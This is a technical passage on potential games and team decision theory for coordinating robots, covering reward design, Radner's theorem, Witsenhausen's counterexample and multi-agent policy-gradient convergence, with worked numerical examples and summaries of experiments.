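The loss grows with the size of the team. If ten robots choose among one site worth 10 and nine sites worth 0.99 each, equal shares lead all ten to the first site, since a share of 1 is better than 0.99, and the team earns 10 instead of 18.91. When the reward has diminishing returns, the team still earns at least half of the optimum at equilibrium. The proof above also covers equal shares in this case, because a robot's share is never less than what it adds and the shares add up to the team's reward.

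Even when rewards are concave, badly chosen individual rewards can lower the total the robots earn. In the search-time example, suppose each site's reward is divided among the robots in proportion to the time they spend there. At an equilibrium, the robots together spend 1.73 units of time at the first site and 0.27 at the second, and earn 9.18 instead of 9.35, because each robot counts the reward it takes from its partner as a gain.

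Equal shares do have the advantage of adding up to the team's reward. With both robots at the first site, the difference rewards add up to 0 although the team earns 10. This matters if the planner hands out real payoffs, but not if the robots only compute their rewards as numbers. Marden and Wierman, in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage*, consider a planner who has no authority to assign self-interested players to resources and can only influence them through how it divides the welfare they produce.

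If the robots differ, equal shares may not even give a potential. Suppose robot 1 detects an object worth 10 with probability 0.9 and robot 2 detects it with probability 0.5. Together they detect it with probability 0.95, so each gets an equal share of 9.5, which is 4.75. Starting from an empty site, robot 1 enters and gains 9, then robot 2 enters and gains 4.75. Robot 1 then leaves and loses 4.75, and robot 2 leaves and loses 5. The site is empty again, so these changes would add up to 0 if the game had an exact potential. They add up to 4, so it has none.

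One remedy is the Shapley value, which gives each robot its average contribution over all the orders in which the robots could arrive. Here robot 1 adds 9 if it comes first and 4.5 if it comes second, so it receives 6.75, and robot 2 receives 2.75. These shares add up to 9.5, and the gains around the cycle now add up to 0. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, note that this method often gives games with equilibria that need no randomization and come close to the optimum. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of possible groups of teammates doubles with every robot that joins a site.

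### Full reward or difference reward

Since the full reward and the difference reward have the same potential, they have the same equilibria. They differ in what a robot has to know and in how clearly it can see the effect of its own action. In the two-site example, a robot can calculate its difference reward from which other robots are at its site, but to calculate the team's total it needs to know where every robot is.

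The full reward is also noisier than the difference reward. Suppose a robot works with 49 others at separate sites, and each of the others independently earns 0 or 2 with equal probability in every round. Their rewards alone make the team's reward fluctuate with a standard deviation of 7, so the robot needs many rounds to notice that a better action raises its own contribution by 1. The difference reward cancels the others' fluctuations entirely.

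The same cancellation can be harmful when robots break down. If two robots search the first site for one unit of time each, the team earns 8.65 there and each robot's difference reward is 2.33. If one robot fails and its findings are lost, the team's reward drops to 6.32, but the survivor's difference reward rises to 6.32. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever the reward is submodular, each survivor's current plan appears to contribute at least as much after a failure as before.

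For a fixed set of teammates, the two rewards still rank a robot's options the same way, so the problem arises in planners that learn from scores collected over time. The current plan's score goes up just when the robot should reconsider that plan. Nguyen and colleagues therefore let every robot plan with the full team reward. That reward is hard to learn from when the others' plans are uncertain, so each robot improves its own plan while treating the others' latest plans as fixed. In their simulated data-gathering missions with frequent failures, this worked substantially better than the best existing methods.

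### Rewards that depend only on neighbors

Whether a difference reward is local depends on the team's reward. In the load example, what a robot adds depends on the total effort, so it needs information about every other robot. Li and Marden asked whether rewards can depend only on a robot's neighbors in a communication network and still produce a game whose equilibria are all optimal. They proved that this is impossible in general if the rule for computing rewards is the same in every network and treats robots in identical surroundings alike.

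To see why, suppose six robots in a line each see only the robots next to them, and their total effort should be 6. In one case, robots 1 to 4 can each give anything from 0 to 1, while robots 5 and 6 always give 3. The only optimum is for robots 1 to 4 to give 0, so the rewards must make that an equilibrium. In another case, all six robots can give anything from 0 to 1. If they all give 0, robots 1 to 3 see exactly what they saw at that optimum, and so do robots 4 to 6 if the line is read from the other end. This is therefore an equilibrium too, but the total is 0, and the optimum is for all six to give 1.

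Li and Marden avoid this by adding a state, a set of variables that carries over from one round to the next. Each robot keeps an estimate of every robot's action. In each round, it can change its own action and pass part of any estimate to a neighbor, which lowers its own estimate and raises the neighbor's by the same amount.

Suppose three robots in a line each give an effort of 2. Each starts with an estimate of 6 for its own effort and 0 for the others'. The three estimates of robot 1's effort are 6, 0 and 0, which average to its true effort of 2. If robot 1 raises its effort by 0.5, it adds 1.5 to its own estimate, and the average rises to 2.5. Passing estimates between robots leaves the average unchanged, so if the robots ever agree on an estimate, it must be correct.

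Each robot's cost is the sum of the team's cost, evaluated at its own estimates and at each neighbor's, plus a penalty for disagreeing with its neighbors. Li and Marden prove that if the team's cost is smooth and convex (equivalently, if its reward is smooth and concave), the equilibria are exactly the states in which all estimates are correct and the actions are optimal. The result also requires the network to be connected and to meet one of several mild conditions, such as having an odd number of robots.

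Their learning result relies on a potential defined for games with a state. In any given state, when one agent changes its action, its cost and the potential must change by the same amount. The potential must also keep its value in the next round if no agent makes a further change, so that progress carries over. The potential they propose is the sum of the team's cost at every robot's estimates and the disagreements on every link. For it to match the robots' costs exactly, a robot's penalty must also include its neighbors' disagreements with other robots, because passing on an estimate changes those too, but the formula in the paper includes only the robot's own links.

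In a simulation, ten agents divided their traffic among five routes with randomly chosen quadratic congestion costs, and each agent could observe at most two others. Gradient play did worse than a central gradient method in the early rounds but took about as long to converge. The drawback of the design is the memory and communication it needs, since every agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's action.

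### Robots that can only make short moves

In log-linear learning, described earlier, an agent chooses among all its actions each time. A robot on a warehouse floor can only move to a nearby spot, and this changes how much time it spends in each spot over the long run. Suppose a corridor has three equally good cells. A robot at either end can stay or move to the middle, and a robot in the middle can stay or move to either end. If it always picks among the cells it can reach with equal probability, it spends 3/7 of its time in the middle and 2/7 at each end. Log-linear learning would give 1/3 for each cell, because the potential is the same everywhere.

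In *Cooperative Control and Potential Games*, Marden, Arslan and Shamma adapt the learning rules to such restricted moves. In each round, one robot picks each neighboring cell as a trial move with the same fixed probability, here 1/3, wherever it stands, and otherwise stays where it is. It then chooses between the trial cell and its present one with the usual exponential weights. In the corridor, the robot now moves from an end to the middle with probability 1/3 × 1/2, the same as for moving back, so it spends equal time in each cell. With unequal rewards, the formula exp(P/τ) holds again, provided the robots can reach every joint position in steps and can retrace each step.

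The paper also covers decisions by groups of robots, and tasks whose rewards and available moves change over time. For these changing tasks, it introduces "sometimes weakly acyclic games" and learning rules that still lead to an equilibrium. Lim also studied changing environments in *Potential game based cooperative control in dynamic environments* and built an experimental test bed for them.

### Experiments on sharing out work

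Smyrnakis and Veres tested a method based on fictitious play, in which each robot estimates from its teammates' past actions how likely they are to choose each action, then chooses its best response to those estimates. Ordinary fictitious play gives all past choices equal weight. Their version uses a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity, so that robots adapt faster when a teammate changes its behavior. All of their tests were simulations.

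In one of them, 5 to 40 robots chose among 5, 10 or 20 areas of a warehouse containing hazardous objects. The robots had different sensors and batteries, so their chances of detecting each hazard differed. The team's reward was the expected value of the hazards it detected minus a travel penalty. The detection part is submodular, but an extra robot can lower the reward because of the travel penalty, so the one-half guarantee does not apply.

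The robots negotiated for 50 rounds before moving, and Smyrnakis and Veres repeated each setting 100 times. They compared fictitious play with a genetic algorithm, a central search method that assigned all the robots at once. With 5 or 10 areas the two did about equally well, except that fictitious play did better in the largest teams with 5 areas. With 20 areas, fictitious play did significantly better. For 40 robots and 20 areas, it needed about 4.5 seconds of computing per robot, while the genetic algorithm needed 27 seconds for one run and 945 seconds for the best of 50 runs. An older variant of fictitious play scored 3% higher in that setting but took 8.4 seconds. None of these methods is certain to find the optimum, so the comparison does not show how far the robots were from it.

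In another simulation, two robots carried a heavy object through corridors and had to choose the same maneuver at each of 27 checkpoints. At 23 of them, only one maneuver worked, and the robots agreed on it at once. At the other four, two maneuvers worked equally well, and the robots needed an average of 23 to 30 rounds to settle on one. They completed the task in all 100 runs. With the older variant, they did so in 34% of runs, because nothing in the rewards favored one maneuver over the other.

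### Experiments on avoiding collisions

Motion planners often create a potential game by making collision penalties symmetric. *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (Mai, Liwang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes each robot for straying from its own route, for control effort, and for coming too close to others. Two robots that come too close receive the same penalty. The potential is the sum of every robot's route and control penalties, plus each pair's proximity penalty counted once.

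Counting the shared penalty only once in the potential can lead to a worse outcome for the robots as a group. Suppose one robot could give way at a cost of 3, and a near miss adds a cost of 2 for each of the two robots. Giving way would raise the potential cost from 2 to 3, so neither robot gives way, although the near miss has a total cost of 4. Doubling the penalty in each robot's calculation corrects this, since the potential then equals the total of the original costs.

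The robots take turns replanning, and each changes its plan only if it gains at least ε, which guarantees that they stop after finitely many changes. The potential may have several local minima, and the order of turns decides which one the robots reach. Checking every order would take too much computation, so Mai and colleagues accept any local minimum without collisions.

They simulated teams of 3 to 15 quadrotors, with 50 runs for each team size and noise level, and report no collisions with their full method. A variant that did not allow for disturbances had collisions at higher noise levels. They also tested the method on small four-wheeled vehicles at a crossing, with three vehicles in one scenario and four in the other. In both, a turning vehicle gave way to one going straight, and no two vehicles came closer than 0.4 m; the collision threshold was 0.3 m. These two scenarios show that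 the planner runs on real vehicles, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail.

Robots can plan this way without communicating if each one makes assumptions about the others. In *Imagined Potential Games* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each robot assumes that the others weigh costs as it does, solves a potential game on its own, takes the first step of its plan and then solves the game again. In simulated narrow hallways, robots reached their goals in all 20 trials, against 14 of 20 for ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance method. At a T-shaped junction, the figures were 19 and 11. Neither method had any collisions, and every failure happened because robots ran out of time. Identical robots in symmetric positions could still block each other, so Sun and colleagues randomly varied the robots' parameters. When a deadlock occurred, they changed the behavior of one robot picked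 at random.

A planner can compare several local optima instead of accepting whichever one the robots happen to reach. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (Imran, Peters and colleagues, 2026) does this by sorting paths into homotopy classes. Two paths belong to the same class if one can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle, so passing a robot on the left and passing it on the right are in different classes. The planner lists combinations of classes for the whole team, scores them for length, smoothness and crowding, and solves a potential game for each of the best few. It then carries out the best solution and repeats the process as the robots move.

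In 100 randomized simulations with three robots, they compared this planner with a potential game that started from straight-line paths and with a version of ORCA for wheeled robots. The table gives averages.

| Planner | Time to finish | Smallest distance between robots | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homotopy-guided game | 16.06 s | 2.53 m | 5.81 m |
| Straight-line game | 17.73 s | 2.06 m | 5.65 m |
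| ORCA version | 17.81 s | 1.95 m | 5.73 m |

The homotopy-guided robots took slightly longer paths but finished about 9% sooner and kept farther apart. Of the 300 individual trips, 171 were fastest under this planner, 30 under the straight-line game and 99 under ORCA.

Imran and colleagues also ran the two game-based planners on Jackal robots, which are small wheeled research vehicles. A central computer did the planning, and motion-capture cameras tracked positions. When all the robots followed their plans, both planners reproduced the paths from the simulation. When an unpredictable pedestrian replaced one robot, the homotopy-guided planner found a way around, while the straight-line planner's solver crashed.

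Even so, they say they cannot claim global optimality, because the problem is not convex. Within each combination of classes, the solver finds only a local optimum, and the planner discards most combinations based on a rough score. To see how much this filter might miss, they solved the game for every combination in 100 simulations per team size. The combination with the best solution was always among the 3 highest-ranked for three robots, the 8 highest-ranked for four and the 22 highest-ranked for five. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with team size. With the more thorough of their two solvers, average planning time rose from 44 milliseconds for three robots to 1.27 seconds for six, compared with the plans' time step of 0.1 seconds.

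## What changes when the agents know different things?

In the load example, every robot knows that the load is 10. But often each agent knows only part of what the reward depends on, and its teammates know other parts. For example, two robots might each estimate the load with a sensor whose reading the other cannot see. Team theory is the study of such groups. According to the short history in Saldi (2017), *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies*, Jacob Marschak introduced it in the 1950s to describe agents who act separately but share one objective, and Roy Radner proved its central theorem in 1962.

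### Choosing rules instead of actions

In a team problem, the state of the world is random. Each agent i receives a signal yᵢ, which may carry some information about the state, and then chooses an action. All agents receive the same reward, which depends on the state and on all the actions. Since an agent must be ready for any signal, it chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for each signal it might receive. The team optimum is the set of policies, one for each agent, with the highest expected reward.

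This is again a common-reward game, but the agents now choose rules instead of actions. Team theorists call its Nash equilibria person-by-person optimal, and Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, use the two terms as synonyms. Every team optimum is person-by-person optimal, by the same argument as when agents choose actions.

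Whether the converse holds depends largely on where the signals come from. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, call a team static if its signals depend only on chance, and dynamic if at least one agent's action affects what another agent observes.

### Two robots with separate sensors

Suppose two robots must together supply an effort that matches a target θ, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A negative effort is a push in the opposite direction. Robot i's sensor reads yᵢ, which is θ plus noise. The noise has variance 1 and is independent between the robots. The shared reward is the one from the load example with θ in place of 10:

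−(x₁ + x₂ − θ)² − x₁² − x₂².

Half of the variance in a reading comes from noise, so robot 1's best estimate of θ is y₁/2. This is also its best estimate of the other robot's reading. If robot 2 follows the rule x₂ = by₂, robot 1 expects it to supply by₁/2. Robot 1's best response is half of the gap it expects:

x₁ = (y₁/2 − by₁/2)/2 = (1 − b)y₁/4.

The two rules are best responses to each other when b = (1 − b)/4, which gives b = 0.2. If the robots start at zero and take turns adjusting their rules, their multipliers are 0.25, 0.1875, 0.203, 0.199 and so on. Simultaneous responses also settle with more robots than in the load example, where three robots cycled. With N robots, each round of simultaneous responses multiplies a common error in the rules by −(N − 1)/4, so four robots still settle.

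Under these rules, the team's mean squared distance from the target is 0.44 and its effort penalty is 0.16, so its expected reward is −0.6. The table compares this reward with what the robots could get if they knew less or more.

| What each robot knows | Best rule | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the distribution of θ | xᵢ = 0 | −1 |
| Its own reading | xᵢ = 0.2yᵢ | −0.6 |
| Both readings | xᵢ = (y₁ + y₂)/9 | −0.556 |
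| θ itself | xᵢ = θ/3 | −0.333 |

Here, a radio link that lets the robots share their readings raises the reward by only 0.044 per decision. The robots' total effort is 0.2 times the sum of the two readings without the link and 0.222 times that sum with it. Their efforts add, so the total already combines both readings, and nearly all of the gain from the link comes from splitting the effort evenly. Better sensors would help more, since halving the noise variance in both raises the reward to −0.5 without any communication. This ranking could reverse in a different task, such as one where robot 1 has to match a number that only robot 2 can see. Improving robot 1's own sensor would not help there, but the link would help a great deal.

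Replacing θ with each robot's own estimate in θ/3, the best action for a known target, gives xᵢ = yᵢ/6 and an expected reward of −0.611, slightly below the optimum. This rule falls short because each robot acts as if its partner had the same estimate. On average, the partner's estimate is closer to zero than the robot's own, so the partner does less than the rule assumes and the robot should do more. *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* (Gattami, 2017) reports that researchers believed for a while that this kind of substitution was optimal for teams with quadratic costs, as it is for a single decision-maker.

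### Radner's theorem

The rules xᵢ = 0.2yᵢ are a Nash equilibrium. Radner's theorem shows that they are also the team optimum, even if the robots may use curved or irregular rules. As Sanjari and Yüksel restate it, a set of rules in a static team is optimal if four conditions hold:

- The reward is jointly concave and differentiable in the agents' actions, for essentially every state of the world.
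- The expected reward has an upper bound.
- The rules are stationary, which means that for essentially every signal an agent might receive, the slope of the expected reward in its own action is zero.
- The expected reward is "locally finite" at these rules. Roughly, it stays finite when the agents move their rules a little toward any others that have a finite expected reward, even if they move by different amounts.

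In 1982 Krainak, Speyer and Marcus relaxed the last condition. They required that, for every set of alternative rules with a finite expected reward, the first-order gain from moving any one agent's rule toward its alternative has a finite expectation. The proof needs a condition of this kind because it adds up the agents' separate slopes, as the proof for full information does, and the sum is meaningless if some slopes are infinite. If the reward is strictly concave, the optimal rules are unique.

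The expected reward remains concave in the agents' rules when they have private information, because no agent's action affects any agent's signal. Under the average of two sets of rules, each agent responds to each signal with the midpoint of the two actions those rules prescribe. In any given state of the world, the agents receive the same signals whichever rules they use, so their joint action under the averaged rules is the midpoint of the two original joint actions. Because the reward is concave in the joint action, the reward at this midpoint is at least the average of the two original rewards. Since this is true in every state, it is also true of the expected reward.

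The reward need not be concave in every state. Yüksel and Saldi give an example in which the agents minimize a cost, so the corresponding condition is convexity. The cost is not convex in a tenth of the states, but the agents cannot tell these apart from a much larger group of states in which it is strongly convex. Averaged over both groups, the cost is convex, and so is the team problem.

When the reward is quadratic and all the variables are normally distributed, Radner also showed that the optimal rules are linear. Gattami (2015), in *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints*, gives a short proof, which is easy to follow in the example. At the rules xᵢ = 0.2yᵢ, robot 1's slope is proportional to

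0.4y₁ + 0.2y₂ − θ.

The covariance of this expression with y₁ is 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 − 1 = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so y₁ carries no information about whether robot 1 should do more or less. A curved rule could help only by using such information.

Gattami extends the result to teams with limits on their average squared effort. When a limit must hold every time, the best rule may not be linear. For example, if an agent must come within 1 of a number x with the least effort, its best rule is to do nothing when x is between −1 and 1 and otherwise to go just far enough.

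In an infinitely large team, bad rules can be person-by-person optimal. Suppose infinitely many robots share a reward equal to minus the average of (xᵢ − θ)². One robot's rule has no effect on the average, so it is an equilibrium for every robot to always choose 100. Sanjari and Yüksel instead take the optimal rules for N agents, let N grow, and prove that under certain convergence conditions the limit is optimal for the infinite team.

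### When an action changes what a teammate sees

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a small example in which Radner's argument breaks down. A cart starts at a random position s, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first agent sees s exactly and moves the cart by a, which is costly. The second agent sees the new position s + a with added noise w of variance 1, and moves the cart back by b at no cost. The team wants the cart to end at 0, and its expected cost is

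E[k²a² + (s + a − b)²],

where k sets the price of the first agent's effort. So one agent knows everything but pays to act, while the other acts for free but sees poorly.

For any given s, the cost is a convex quadratic function of a and b, as in Radner's theorem. But the second agent's signal depends on a, so the team is dynamic. Averaging two sets of rules no longer averages the actions, because the second agent's averaged rule responds to a different signal.

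Numbers make the failure visible. Researchers usually test the problem at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Suppose that the first agent moves the cart to αs and the second subtracts β times its reading. The expected cost is then

(1 − α)² + 25α²(1 − β)² + β².

Two pairs of linear rules tie for the lowest cost, 0.96. In one, α and β are both about 0.958, so the first agent hardly moves the cart and the second does nearly all of the moving. In the other, both are about 0.042, and the first agent does nearly all of the moving. The average of the two pairs has α = β = 0.5 and a cost of 2.06. A convex cost would be at most 0.96 there, so the cost is not convex in the rules.

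Both pairs are Nash equilibria among all rules, not just linear ones, because each agent's best response to a linear rule is also linear. For the second agent, this is true because the cart's position stays normally distributed when the first agent's rule is linear.

Witsenhausen found rules that cost less than half as much. The first agent moves the cart to 5 if s is positive and to −5 if s is negative, which costs 0.404 on average. The second agent then only has to tell 5 from −5 through noise with a standard deviation of 1. It almost always can, so the remaining error adds only about 0.00002. The first agent's move helps the second agent see where the cart is, which engineers call signaling.

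Linear rules do worse because they cannot signal in this way. They leave the cart's position normally distributed with some variance v, and the second agent's mean squared error is then v/(1 + v). That is close to 1 unless v is small, and v is small only if the first agent makes almost the whole move itself and incurs the penalty for it.

### How low the cost can go

Bansal and Başar found that placing the two levels at about ±4, the average distance of s from 0, lowers the cost to 0.365. Later searches lowered it further by using more levels and letting each one slope slightly, so that the first agent does not have to move the cart all the way to a fixed point. Li, Marden and Shamma turned the problem into a potential game and reached the lowest cost known at the time.

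Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) improved on this in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. They restricted positions to a fine grid and had the agents take turns adopting the best response to each other's rule. The result depends on the starting point, so they began with k = 3, at which the first agent should hardly move the cart, and lowered k in stages to 0.2, starting each stage from the previous solution. Steps appeared in the first agent's rule when k reached 0.4 to 0.6.

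| Rules at k = 0.2, σ = 5 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rules | 0.960 |
| Two levels at ±5 | 0.404 |
| Two levels at about ±4 | 0.365 |
| Potential-game search | 0.16708 |
| Turn-taking on a fine grid | 0.16692 |

*Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems* (2016) reports a cost that was again the lowest to date. Several different methods have now reached costs near 0.167, which suggests that the optimum is not much lower, but this has not been proved. According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), the lowest known cost is 12.5 times a proven lower bound, so the optimum could be as low as about 0.013. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) showed that rules based on fixed levels can come within a constant factor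 of the optimum. Linear rules have no such guarantee, since Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that for suitable k and σ, the cost of linear rules can exceed that of level-based rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

Saldi proves that optimal rules exist, but nobody has a formula for them at the benchmark. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025), Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous write the conditions for person-by-person optimality as two coupled integral equations and solve them numerically. They find that linear rules are best for only some values of k and σ. A solution to these equations need not be the optimum, because the two linear pairs above are also person-by-person optimal.

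*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for any k, because the cart starts so close to 0 that signaling is not worthwhile. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at or above a threshold that rises toward 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, far above the benchmark value of k = 0.2.

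Below the threshold, the first agent's optimal rule moves the cart so that the ratio of its new position to its old one does not approach a limit as the starting position gets farther from 0. Lu and Li conclude that no formula from a very broad class, which includes everything built in finitely many steps from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, can describe the rule exactly. Simple rules may still come extremely close to the optimal cost.

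Longer chains of agents are harder still. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, study chains in which each middle agent must read its predecessor's signal and, with the same move, send one to its successor. With three agents, they found three local minima even when only the last agent may use a nonlinear rule. A small change in the variance of the starting position can make the best solution jump from one minimum to another.

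### Conditions that restore convexity

The incentive to signal disappears if the second agent already knows whatever the first could tell it. Ho and Chu showed in 1972 that linear rules are optimal for teams with quadratic costs and normal variables if any agent whose signal depends on another's action also knows everything the other knew when it acted. Such teams are called partially nested. Witsenhausen's problem meets this condition if the second agent also sees s. It can then work out exactly where the cart is and move it to 0 without adding to the team's cost, so the total cost is 0. A perfect link therefore eliminates the team's entire loss, whereas it was worth 0.044 to the two robots.

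Yüksel and Saldi generalize this with Witsenhausen's method of rewriting a dynamic team as a static one. The method draws the second agent's signal from a fixed distribution that no action affects, then multiplies the cost by a correction for how likely that signal would have been given the first agent's action. If the cost is convex and the rewriting leaves it unchanged, the team problem is convex. In Witsenhausen's problem, the correction contains a bell-shaped function of the first agent's action, and the corrected cost is not convex.

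Some teams pass this test even though their agents could signal. In one of Yüksel and Saldi's examples, two controllers each steer their own system and could send messages through a third system that both influence and observe. The optimal rules are linear, and messages would have no value because each controller already sees its own system more clearly than the other does and the cost function depends only on those two separate systems.

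Linear rules can also be optimal in a problem that is not convex. Suppose the second agent sees only a + w and must guess s, so the cost is k²a² + (s − b)². This is the standard problem of sending a number over a noisy channel with limited power, and linear rules solve it. Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that linear rules are optimal in a family of such problems if the cost contains no product of the two agents' decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because expanding (s + a − b)² gives the term −2ab.

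Changing the objective can have the same effect. In a 2017 paper, Gattami has the team minimize the worst-case ratio of its cost to s² + w², instead of its average cost. Linear rules are then optimal, provided the penalty on effort is large enough relative to the ratio the team can achieve, and a standard convex program finds them. At k² = 0.1, the best guaranteed ratio is about 0.09. A team that does not trust its probabilities might want this guarantee, but the linear rules give up the reduction in average cost that signaling offers.

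### Planning over many steps

Most real teams act repeatedly, and each agent's observations depend on what everyone did before. The number of rules then grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Over five steps, an agent with two actions and two possible observations per step can face 31 sequences of past observations, so it has 2³¹ rules, or about 2 billion. Two such agents have about 5 × 10¹⁸ pairs of rules.

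Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They studied teams with a common reward, finitely many states, actions and observations, and a fixed number of steps. Even with two agents, deciding whether the team can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Some problems in NEXP are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. The corresponding claim for NP-complete problems is still unproven.

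Planning with imperfect observations is hard for a single agent and harder for a team. A single agent can compress its whole history into a probability distribution over the current state and plan from that. An agent in a team would also need to know what its teammates have seen, because that determines what they will do, but it cannot observe their histories.

One-shot problems can also be hard. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed in 1985 that finding the best rules for a static team with finite lists of signals and actions is NP-hard, even with two agents. Radner's theorem does not cover finite lists of actions.

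## What happens to concavity when agents learn policies?

Agents in team theory know the probabilities they face and can work out their rules in advance. A robot that does not know how its actions affect the world has to learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy in response to the rewards it observes. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. The expected reward is then a function of these probabilities instead of the actions, and it is usually not jointly concave, even when all agents receive the same reward and can see everything.

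### The matching example with probabilities

Let p be the probability that the first agent in the matching example plays a, and q the probability that the second does. Their expected reward is

2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

This is linear in p when q is fixed, and in q when p is fixed. But it is 1 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 1) and only 0.75 at (0.5, 0.5), so it is not jointly concave.

The slope is 3q − 1 in p and 3p − 1 in q. If both probabilities start below 1/3, both slopes are negative, and gradient play takes the agents to (0, 0), where both always play b. For example, a step size of 0.1 takes them from (0.3, 0.2) to (0.26, 0.19) and then to (0.217, 0.168). With small steps, the agents end up at (0, 0) whenever p + q starts below 2/3, which is true of 2/9 of all possible starting points. Whenever p + q starts above 2/3, they reach the better outcome, where both always play a. This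 includes agents who start by choosing a and b with equal probability.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, use this game to show what goes wrong in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They compare the two agents with a single controller that chooses the joint action. If the controller plays both-a with probability x and both-b with probability y, its expected reward is 2x + y, which is linear and so has no suboptimal local maximum. A controller that always plays both-b can raise its expected reward from 1 to 1.1 by moving a tenth of its probability to both-a. If two independent agents each switch from b to a a tenth of the time, they both play a only 1% of the time, mismatch 18% of the time and earn 0.83 on average.

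The problem therefore comes from requiring independent policies. The midpoint between both agents always playing a and both always playing b is a fair coin flip between those two outcomes. Agents cannot produce that distribution without a shared signal, so the set of distributions they can produce is not convex.

The same problem arises in every finite common-reward game whose agents randomize independently. The expected reward is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so it can curve only when at least two agents change their probabilities at once. If it curves downward when p and q rise together, it curves upward when one rises and the other falls. It is jointly concave only if no agent's effect on the reward depends on what the others do, and in that case the agents have nothing to coordinate.

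Losing concavity in this way does not always create a trap. If the robots in the load example randomize over their efforts, the expected reward is again not jointly concave in their probabilities. But independent randomizing is a special case of a mediator's random draw, so Neyman's theorem still applies, and in the only equilibrium every robot gives the optimal effort with certainty.

The problem gets worse when actions also change the state that the agents face next. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, describes earlier results on systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Fazel and colleagues proved that gradient methods can find the best policy for a single controller, although its cost is not convex in the policy. Mazumdar and colleagues then constructed games among several controllers with different costs,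 in which gradient play may not converge even when it starts near an equilibrium.

### Markov potential games

A Markov game is a game played over changing states. In each step, the agents see the current state, choose actions and receive rewards, and the state and actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Agent i's value is its expected total reward from a starting state s under the joint policy π:

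Vᵢ(s, π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the agent's reward at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its size.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call such a game a Markov potential game if there is one function Φ such that, for every agent i, every state s and all policies,

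Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

This is the definition of an exact potential, with policies in place of actions and long-run values in place of rewards. If all agents receive the same reward in every state, their common value is a potential. The matching example is a Markov potential game with one state.

A potential in every state does not guarantee a potential for the whole game. Leonardos and colleagues show this with two agents, A and B, and two states. In state 0, A receives 2 and B receives nothing. In state 1, B receives 2 and A receives nothing. Each state alone is a potential game because the agents' actions don't change the rewards within it. But the agents stay in the same state if they choose the same action and switch states if they choose different ones. In state 0, A wants to match B's choice and B wants to differ, as in matching pennies,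 and in state 1 they swap roles. Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes, and this game has none.

Conversely, a game as a whole can have a potential even though its first state does not. Suppose that in the first state each agent's gain is the other's loss, and in the next step each agent receives the other's first reward divided by γ. Over the two steps, both agents get the same discounted total, the sum of their first rewards.

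Potentials in each state do add up to a potential for the whole game if the agents' actions don't affect the next state. The whole game also has a potential if each agent's actions move only that agent, as in teams of vehicles, and the rewards in each step have a potential that tracks an agent's gain from changing its own position as well as its own action. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, develop conditions for cars rewarded for holding a speed, avoiding collisions and riding smoothly. They trained a policy for merging onto a highway and tested it on simulated and recorded traffic. The policy did better than single-agent learning and the recorded human drivers on some measures of safety, energy use and comfort.

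### Why independent learning converges

Even a single agent's value is usually not concave in its policy. Suppose a robot must pass two doors in a row and chooses correctly at the first with probability p₁ and at the second with probability p₂. It earns 1 if it passes both, so its expected reward is p₁p₂, which is not concave. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so a robot that learns by following slopes gets stuck there.

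Now let one run in ten start between the doors. The expected reward becomes

0.9p₁p₂ + 0.1p₂.

The slope in p₂ is always at least 0.1, so p₂ rises to 1. The slope in p₁ is then 0.9, so p₁ rises to 1 too. The reward is still not concave, but the robot can no longer get stuck short of the optimum.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the general version of this property gradient domination. If runs can start in any state, an agent can't gain more from changing its policy than D/(1 − γ) times the largest gain estimated from its slopes. D measures how much more often some policy would visit a state than runs start there. If only one run in a thousand started between the doors, the robot would still learn, but D would be larger and progress from (0, 0) much slower.

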